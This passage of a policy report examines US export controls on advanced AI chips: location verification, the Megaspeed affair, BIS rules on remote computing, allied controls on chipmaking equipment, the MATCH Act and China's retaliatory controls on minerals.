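Engineers have demonstrated a rudimentary form of location verification on H100s. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. It will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia offers the software to data-centre customers as an option, which can help an honest owner keep track of its chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

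The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would have the Commerce Secretary require exported advanced chips to include a way to verify their location, using techniques that are feasible when the law is enacted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, but it was still a bill when Avellar and Grunewald's paper came out in September.

Location checks don't show BIS who is using a chip that stays in its permitted location, and who is using the chips is part of the dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Ansari considers ways to monitor use directly. Software trained on power and network data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to hide their activity. Meters built into chips could count their calculations, but Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months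 to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

### What industry says about compulsory checks

Nvidia mainly argues that existing checks work, but the dummy servers apparently got past an audit by a company that had strong reasons to look carefully. Nvidia also says that building data centres from smuggled parts makes little sense because it supports only authorised products. This argument has some merit, since a cluster of thousands of chips needs repairs and software updates. But Chinese buyers allegedly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on smuggled servers in a few weeks, so they evidently expected to get them working.

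Nvidia also opposes any built-in "kill switch" or back door that would let someone disable its chips remotely, because hackers could use it too. This is a strong objection to remote shutdown, but a location check only requires the chip to reply to a message. The extra software could still contain a security flaw, and operators of data centres that run sensitive work may not want their chips connecting to an outside server at all.

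Foreign customers may also worry about what other data the chips send. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back-door risks in the H20. Nvidia denied building any back doors. A compulsory American check could help that suspicion spread and push some buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Supporters can reply that a public technical standard, which outside experts could inspect, would reveal what the software sends. This would probably do more to reassure an ordinary company in Malaysia than a foreign government that distrusts Washington.

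On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to Jensen Huang and the board, just before Huang was due to face questions in Congress about export controls. A senior officer may catch suspicious buyers whom a sales team would let through. But Nvidia can't inspect every reseller's warehouse, and its staff have no legal power to seize servers.

A compulsory system would work best on chips that Nvidia has not yet sold. Nvidia could update older chips through software, but it can't make smugglers install the update.

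## Subsidiaries and rented computing in third countries

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling any into China. A foreign subsidiary can buy them for a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, or the company can rent time on chips that someone else owns there. In both cases its engineers use the chips over the internet without moving them, so a location check would show no violation.

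Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, including a subsidiary abroad. Renting computing overseas still looked lawful, because the data centre ships nothing to its customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, out of all proportion to their economies. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, citing press reports, wrote in November 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

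| Period | Purchase by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | Rental from a foreign data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Usually no licence outside the restricted countries | Apparently lawful |
| 17 November 2023 to 12 May 2025 | Licence needed | Apparently lawful; BIS now disputes this for some rentals |
| 13 May 2025 to 30 May 2026 | Licence needed, according to BIS, but exporters were unsure | As before |
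| 31 May to 18 November 2026 | Licence needed | As before |
| From 19 November 2026 | Licence needed | Chips need a licence above 12 million TPP, or if a restricted company is the main user |

### The year of doubt over subsidiaries

BIS caused the confusion over subsidiaries by moving the licence requirement within its regulations. It had originally put the requirement in § 744.23, with other controls on users and uses. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to § 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide licensing scheme. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters couldn't tell whether the older requirement still applied.

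BIS did not settle the question until Sunday 31 May 2026, more than a year later. In guidance issued that day, it said that the requirement had applied all along, and that its promise not to enforce covered only sales to companies without a parent in China or another restricted country. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, add that GAO had increased the confusion on 12 May by finding that the 2025 announcement was itself a "rule", which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. But GAO had no power to make BIS enforce anything.

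Just before the guidance came out, an unsigned paper circulating in Washington warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". A Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), cites one unnamed chip industry source who estimated that exporters had sold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through the gap. Even 200,000 would be more than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024, but Reuters did not say how its only source for the figure had arrived at it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, also thought Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale". Officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

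Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already imposed the licence requirement on it by letter. If so, Nvidia could not have legally sold hundreds of thousands of chips directly to Chinese subsidiaries. But the letter did not bind the server builders and distributors that sell many of Nvidia's chips. One of these companies might have read the May 2025 announcement as permission for a sale that Nvidia could not make, though nobody has publicly shown that this happened.

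BIS told "bona fide" data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they could keep using and servicing chips bought during the gap. It did not define "bona fide". Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026).

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. By November 2025 it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg figures in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That would buy about 130,000 H100s at the roughly $35,000 each that Earthmade paid, though some of the hardware was probably newer and more expensive.

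Buying so many chips was legal in itself, but US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted some of them to China. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce and Justice departments set out the history of their investigation in a joint statement in mid-November 2026. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, but had announced no charges against Megaspeed by the time of the statement.

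Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with American export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

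BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List without proving a crime. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said on 13 November that four agencies had wanted the listing for months, "But Commerce has the pen". The joint statement didn't explain the delay. McGuire objected that Megaspeed had kept buying chips after Nvidia's ban, and asked whether the ban had covered its subsidiaries. Nvidia's ban could stop only sales that Nvidia controlled, but an Entity Listing would have applied to every seller.

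Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* summarises a more serious allegation by the New York Times, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions in a way that would let a planned Malaysian data centre supply a Chinese technology company. The centre's operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. No official inquiry has confirmed this allegation. In the joint statement, the departments credited Lutnick's leadership for the Megaspeed investigation.

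BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025. The listing took effect as soon as BIS made it available for public inspection, and licence applications face a presumption of denial. One of the seven companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called Apex's inclusion a mistake and said the subsidiary had never diverted controlled chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

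About 17 months passed between the inspection and the listing. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid warning suspects, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since agents came to its office. BIS's procedures don't explain the wait either, because it took about a day to act against Anthropic's models.

The affair also cost Jensen Huang his job for 11 days. The New York Times reported that he had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and that American intelligence suspected her of spying for China. On 8 November he told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife, without naming anyone. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November, shortly after reports of a separate relationship with an executive who reported to him, as The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* recounts.

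Reuters could not verify the spying allegations, and Beijing called them groundless. According to MeriTalk, Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised its secrets or national security. Its board voted to reinstate Huang on 22 November, saying government officials had convinced it that his return posed no security risk. California's attorney general is still investigating whether Nvidia's chips or confidential information reached China, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026).

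### The threshold for rented computing

BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November, four days after Huang's resignation. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence for chips they know will go to a foreign data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. Only the computing power these customers receive counts towards the threshold, so a huge data centre can stay below it if it serves few of them.

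National Law Review converts this threshold into a number of chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them total 11,984,824 and the 758th takes the total over 12 million. The newer B200 has a commonly quoted peak of about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,500 × 8, or 36,000. A data centre exceeds the threshold with 334 of them. Nvidia also sells the B200 in racks of 72. Four full racks stay below the threshold, and five exceed it.

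Suppose a Chinese company rents 757 H100s and gets 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run. The chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. The company would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve those times. The chip threshold therefore allows a good deal of ordinary AI work, but is too low for training a frontier model quickly.

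A company could try to get around this by renting 700 chips from each of several data centres. BIS therefore counts "linked" data centres together if they share work, even if only a digital network connects them. But a company that has already trained its model and wants to run copies for its users could spread them across unconnected data centres, each below the threshold, because the copies don't have to work together.

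BIS also says that an older test, in Section 744.23, has applied since 2023. The section covers chips exported "for" a restricted company, which BIS now reads to include chips for a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the total computing power. A centre with 200 H100s that rents 150 of them to a Shenzhen company fails this test, even though it is far below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. A centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 1,000 to the same company passes the test but exceeds the threshold. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) casts doubt on whether, under this reading, Chinese customers can continue "bare-metal" rentals, in which a customer gets whole servers to itself.

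The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites an earlier Financial Times report that Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business. The limit looks like an attempt to keep their share below half, although it applies to new business rather than total computing power.

### Duties on suppliers, operators and chip factories

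A company that supplies chips to a data centre has to find out who the data centre's customers are. It must obtain details of how the data centre screens them, including whether restricted companies own or control them directly or indirectly. If a Norwegian company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese one, the Chinese company counts as one of those customers. The supplier must also tell the data centre that a later change to restricted use needs permission from BIS.

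BIS will judge applications case by case, so it may approve some large rentals to Chinese companies. If the exporter reports the arrangement, BIS exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users. This lets a Chinese video app keep recommending clips to its users abroad. But the same chips can also train a language model, so enforcing the exemption requires checking how they are used.

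The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who uses the chips. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier reports them monthly. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports must list the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, the product, its total processing performance and the quantity. The Vanguard USA reports that BIS says it may put companies on the Entity List or restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

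The rule also covers chips that a company designs and has a foreign foundry (a contract chip factory) make. This arrangement has gone wrong before, when a chip made by TSMC ended up in Huawei's processors. McGuire complained that the lapse of the Diffusion Rule also ended a duty for foundries to check carefully that they weren't working for Chinese front companies. Foundries have to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. BIS has now removed two ways of rebutting this presumption when the designer is from a restricted country or one of the five newly added countries. Instead, the designer generally needs to be "approved" or "authorized".

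The same duties apply to the companies that package and test finished chips. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry or packager needs a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption, even though BIS has not singled out Israel as a diversion risk.

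Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until about 17 February 2027, 90 days in all, to get a licence. An operator that spent a month collecting information from its customers would have about 60 days left to get a decision, and BIS took 62 days on average in 2025. Comments on the rule close on 19 January, so BIS will have only about four weeks to correct any mistakes before the deadline.

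### Whether BIS can regulate a service

BIS had long treated rented computing as a service outside its rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act to change that. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it had not become law by mid-November. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

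BIS can reasonably argue that it doesn't need the bill because it is licensing the chip's export. It has long refused exports because of what a buyer would do with them, such as build a supercomputer in China. Refusing a chip because its buyer plans to rent it to a Chinese laboratory is similar, so the rule looks fairly strong for new shipments.

BIS's legal argument looks weaker for chips already abroad, where it relies on treating a change of use as an in-country transfer. An operator that was already renting to Chinese companies on 19 November and continues to do so has not changed how its chips are used. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. BIS may not need a strong legal argument, because it can threaten to cut the operator off from future chips, and a data centre that can't buy new chips will soon lose customers.

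The claim that some rentals have been illegal since 2023 is harder to defend. BIS wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves, but many had relied on its advice that computing was a service. A company fined for a rental in 2024 could argue that BIS never gave fair warning. Such a case might be the best chance for a court to decide how far the power goes, because operators that still want American chips have more reason to apply for a licence than to sue.

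The rule applies only when there is an export, so it doesn't cover data centres in the United States. A Chinese company may be able to rent more than 758 H100s in Texas, subject to any other restrictions on it, but a data centre in Johor would need permission to provide the same service. The 12-million test also applies to American companies' data centres abroad.

### Checking foreign operators

BIS has too few officers abroad to inspect many data centres, so the rule makes suppliers do much of the checking. If a data centre does not answer questions about its customers, that counts against the supplier unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

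In colocation, a data centre operator provides the building and electricity, and its tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that these operators may know little about who finally uses the computing power, and that confidentiality agreements bind most data centres. Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers either, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

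Electricity records are only a partial substitute. They could show that a building supposedly full of chips draws too little power. But Tom's Hardware argued, according to The Vanguard USA, that power use alone can't reveal how many chips a data centre has. It also can't reveal who rents them. To find that out, an inspector would need contracts, payments and records of each customer's use, and a front company with a false owner could still pass if its paperwork was good enough.

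Rental has one enforcement advantage over smuggling, which is that an honest operator can cut off a prohibited customer the same day it discovers one. US and Malaysian officials cannot switch off a smuggled server once it is in China. The rental customer still keeps any model it has already trained, so cutting it off is much more useful if the operator discovers it early.

### How Malaysia and Singapore have responded

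Malaysia has the most to lose among the South-East Asian countries, according to CIMB, a Malaysian bank. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. In CIMB's worst case, six months of disruption and the postponement of a quarter of ongoing construction would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports this estimate and says that the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and played down the damage.

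Since July 2025, Malaysia had required companies to meet extra conditions to export or transship advanced American chips. On 12 November, before BIS released its rule, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani promised a law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import. He said some tenants had imported chips and later re-exported them. But CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that on 18 November he said Malaysia had received no evidence of re-exports that broke American rules. The two statements may be consistent, since not every re-export is illegal. By then Malaysia was also investigating Megaspeed's local unit, though Johari had said on 12 November that it had no plans to.

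After BIS listed Megaspeed, Malaysia told data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). This goes further than the Entity List, which restricts supplies of American items but does not generally forbid a landlord from renting a building to a listed company. Malaysia said that only two of the three companies BIS had listed as Malaysian were Malaysian. Singapore agreed to keep discussing Megaspeed with Washington while its own investigation continues.

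Malaysia's disclosure rules would cover only chips under American export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to present its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The 90 days may well end before the bill becomes law. Until it does, BIS will depend heavily on what data centres choose to tell their suppliers.

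## Getting other supplier countries to adopt the same controls

Even if BIS kept every Nvidia chip away from Chinese companies, China could still make its own AI chips with foreign machines and materials. The most important are lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. No American company sells the kinds needed for advanced chips. To keep them out of China, the United States has to persuade other governments to restrict their export or make foreign companies obey American law.

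Where American companies have foreign competitors, a control that only the United States imposes may just shift sales to those competitors. If BIS stops California's Lam Research from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory, Tokyo Electron in Japan may sell it one instead. China would then still get the machine, and Lam would have less money for research.

There is some evidence that foreign suppliers have made sales that US controls blocked American companies from making. For its report *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP collected sales data from five companies that hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. As Washington tightened its controls on the American companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron sold much more to Chinese companies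 on US restriction lists. Chinese factories were buying more from all suppliers in those years, so the American companies would not have made all of these sales even without the controls. But the gap between the American and foreign companies was large for buyers that were already on a list when they bought, and the difference in rules is the obvious explanation.

### What each country supplies

Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has six to 59 manufacturers. So only a few governments have to agree on a chip control, but any one of them can undo it.

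| Supplier | Main products | Where a Chinese buyer could turn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines (ASML) | Nikon and Canon in Japan for older types; no Chinese machine proven in volume production |
| Japan | Machines for coating, etching and depositing layers (Tokyo Electron); photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer | American toolmakers, under US controls; Chinese etching and deposition machines; Chinese photoresist, mostly less advanced |
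| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix and Samsung) | Micron in the United States, under US controls; CXMT in China, which is behind |
| Taiwan | Manufacture and packaging of advanced chips (TSMC) | Samsung and Intel; SMIC in China, at higher cost |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor quickly. According to one analysis cited by the House committee, Huawei's output of its best AI processor would fall from 800,000 in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 if this memory stayed scarce, although other estimates for 2025 were far lower.

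The toolmakers have critical suppliers too. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if it lost this supply for long.

### From October 2022 to September 2023

The first American chip rule, of 7 October 2022, also restricted chipmaking equipment. Officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July 2023, 289 days after the American rule, and the Dutch controls followed on 1 September, 329 days after it.

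The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China since 2019. Its 2023 controls added the best of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The government published the new controls on 30 June, two months before they took effect, and licensed ASML to ship many of the DUV machines until the end of the year.

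Chinese buyers used the time, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third. ASML attributed much of the jump to old Chinese orders, which it could fill because customers elsewhere were postponing theirs. That may be true, but Chinese customers who expected a ban also had a good reason not to postpone their orders.

China kept buying well after the controls took effect. According to the House committee, it spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, so more than half arrived after the Dutch controls began. The eleven-month delay helped Chinese buyers, but the controls' narrow scope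 helped them more.

American companies also profited from the controls' narrow coverage. TrendForce (2025) reports that China accounted for 42% of Lam's sales and 41% of KLA's in 2024, compared with 44% of Tokyo Electron's and 36% of ASML's.

China's share of ASML's sales fell to 29.1% in 2025, and the company expects about 20% for 2026, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). One reason may be that Chinese chipmakers had stockpiled machines. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take years to hurt them.

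### What the allied controls leave out

The three countries restrict a similar list of machines that are useful only for advanced chips. Much other equipment, such as some cleaning and measuring machines, works for both old and new chips. The United States blocks sales of American versions to Chinese companies on the Entity List, but the House Select Committee on the CCP found that no ally restricted all tools and services to those companies. ASML sold most of its dry lithography machines, an older type without the water layer, to China in both 2023 and 2024.

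Listing companies one by one also allows unlisted companies to substitute for listed ones. BIS listed PXW, a factory in Huawei's network, in December 2022. The arm of the Shenzhen city government that owns PXW also owns two other chipmakers, SwaySure and PST, which BIS did not list until December 2024. Both were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024.

Servicing is probably the most important gap. American toolmakers can't maintain machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Dutch and Japanese companies still can, even if they can no longer sell those machines there. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at these factories full time to adjust machines and replace worn parts.

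Estimates of what would happen if suppliers stopped servicing the machines vary. IO+ says that production quality would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, and some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself doubts this, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine needs a new laser from time to time, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. Beijing RSLaser might supply one instead, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. A ban on servicing that still allowed laser exports would therefore achieve much less than its supporters expect.

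### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea did not adopt equipment controls like the Dutch and Japanese ones. In December 2024 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to restrict high-bandwidth memory, as well as chipmaking machines from South Korea, Malaysia, Israel and other countries. It exempted machines made in 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Companies had to comply within about four weeks.

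Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory factories in China with American machines. BIS let them import these machines under a standing permission until 31 December 2025, and now requires annual licences. The two companies need these licences to keep the factories up to date, which gives them a strong reason to obey US rules on memory.

Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, six years after the United States listed Huawei. American rules had long required TSMC to refuse them. The Taiwanese listing matters more for smaller suppliers of materials, parts and construction work, because they must obey Taiwanese law even if American law covers nothing they sell.

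### Persuading allies or overruling them

The Dutch ban on exporting EUV machines to China began with American persuasion. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece, recounts that ASML was about to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer during President Trump's first term. The machine had too little American content for Washington to block the shipment under the rules of the time. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the shipment with the Dutch prime minister, and American officials shared an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the export licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine.

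A control that the Dutch government adopts itself is fairly easy to enforce. ASML applies to the government for a licence, Dutch customs can stop a shipment, and Dutch prosecutors can bring a case. This helps BIS a great deal, because it has very few officers abroad. But persuading a partner to adopt a control takes time, and the partner decides how far to go. More than four years after the first American rule, the United States still hasn't persuaded the Dutch to end servicing.

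The foreign direct product rule works much faster, and big companies would probably obey it. ASML, for example, needs American parts and customers and owns Cymer, which is in California. But the rule would have little power over a subcontractor in Shanghai who repairs ASML's machines, and Dutch officials would have no duty to look for breaches of a foreign law that their own government opposes. ChinaTalk expects that any American administration would enforce such a rule on servicing only as far as it had to.

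Persuasion can also work better with some compulsion behind it. In 2023 the United States began to require its own licences for shipments of two of ASML's older DUV models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to certain Chinese factories. The Dutch government regained authority over these exports in September 2024 by bringing both models under its own controls, which were roughly what Washington wanted. ASML then went back to applying for licences in The Hague.

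### The MATCH Act

Congress is now considering doing this on a much larger scale. In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, its two main controls would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to anyone in China and restrict equipment, parts and servicing for every factory belonging to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei or their subsidiaries, including any set up later.

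The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and the Senate version allows up to 90 more. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on their companies through the foreign direct product rule. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the first deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the extended one on 28 August. That is fast for diplomacy, but it would give Chinese factories five to eight months in which they could stockpile, as they have done before.

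The bill was close to passing in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and a bill to keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months. Negotiators had softened the part on servicing, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than being banned outright from doing so.

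The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that the Dutch wanted to make sure the bill did not pass. The Dutch prefer to judge licences case by case. Their critics in Washington can reply that this approach let China acquire 340 DUV machines. But the Dutch can reasonably complain of unfairness, because the United States has itself been licensing Nvidia's H200 for sale to China.

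ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing in China would cut the company's revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+. The House committee quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that if China couldn't build chip factories, other countries would build them and buy the machines. But he was talking about sales of new machines over a decade, and customers elsewhere won't pay ASML to repair machines in China.

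The hardest question is whether tighter controls would mainly help Chinese toolmakers. The broker Bernstein estimates that their share of equipment sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, a figure Hindustan Times cites in arguing against the bill. The House committee answers that Beijing set targets for home-made lithography machines in 2015, long before the controls, and may already be spending as much as its toolmakers can absorb. But toolmakers also need factories willing to try their early machines and report what goes wrong, and a factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to do that. So the controls probably speed up Chinese toolmakers, most of all in etching and deposition, where they are already near the standard that advanced chips require. In lithography they are much further behind, and a ban could hold China back for years before a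 Chinese machine replaced ASML's.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement has not filled the gap

The Wassenaar Arrangement already coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It has 42 members, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They agree on a common list of goods, and each member then writes the list into its own law and decides which licences to grant.

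Adding anything to the list requires consensus, and Russia is a member. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been able to block additions that would hurt it or China. Taiwan isn't a member. An item on the list can still be exported to China, because no member can veto another's licence. CoCom, the Western group that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, gave its members that veto.

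Some members have worked around the problem by adopting the same new controls at about the same time under national law. In September 2024 BIS began to reward this by letting exporters send certain chipmaking equipment and quantum computers without a licence to countries with matching controls.

Researchers have proposed more ambitious agreements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) names Wassenaar as one model for a system that could stop dangerous AI training by restricting computing power. It also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which fits better because it has inspectors. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the best chips. This would give importing countries a reason to join, but the countries that make the chips and machines would first have to agree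 to withhold them.

### China's controls on minerals

China has used its own export controls to retaliate. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their equipment controls, it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and in military electronics. The requirement took effect 29 days later. China exported neither metal in August, while companies waited for licences.

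| Chinese control | Announced | Took effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | 3 July 2023 | 1 August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | 3 December 2024 | At once | Suspended through 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | 4 April 2025 | At once | In force |
| Wider controls on rare earths, batteries and industrial diamonds | 9 October 2025 | Mostly due in November and December 2025 | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |

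The December 2024 ban came a day after BIS issued its new equipment and memory rule. Part of the October 2025 package copied the foreign direct product rule. It would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value.

China could act this quickly because it did not need allies. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US Geological Survey figures in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. It has less control over the supply of antimony, with 36% of the amount mined, although it also refines much of what other countries mine. Enforcement was imperfect here too. Reuters reported in July 2025 that antimony was still reaching American buyers through Thailand and Mexico.

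The pressure still helped bring about the American reversals on chip-design software and the H20 in July 2025, and later the suspension of the affiliates rule. China suspended some of its own controls in return, but the concession was limited. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research group, told VOA that general licensing and a ban on exports to American military users remain in place (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

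Supporters of the MATCH Act want to keep chipmaking machines out of this kind of bargaining, since a president can suspend a rule but not a statute. Amuse on X objects that this would take away something Trump could offer in return for concessions. Both are right about what the Act would do, and recent experience favours the supporters if the aim is to keep the machines out of China for good. But Beijing could still withhold minerals, and the president would have less to trade for them.

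China's commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures over the November rule on rented computing. Its suspensions run out in January 2027, at least four months before the MATCH Act could bind ASML or Tokyo Electron.

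## Chinese chips and open-weight models as substitutes

A Chinese company that can't get enough Nvidia chips can buy Chinese ones, mostly from Huawei. A customer who loses access to an American model can download an open-weight one. The models are much closer substitutes than the chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, while the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

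### Huawei's output in H100 equivalents

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. These counts overstate Huawei's relative output, because each of its chips does much less work than one of Nvidia's. A fairer comparison weights each chip by its total processing performance (TPP) divided by the H100's, which is 15,832.

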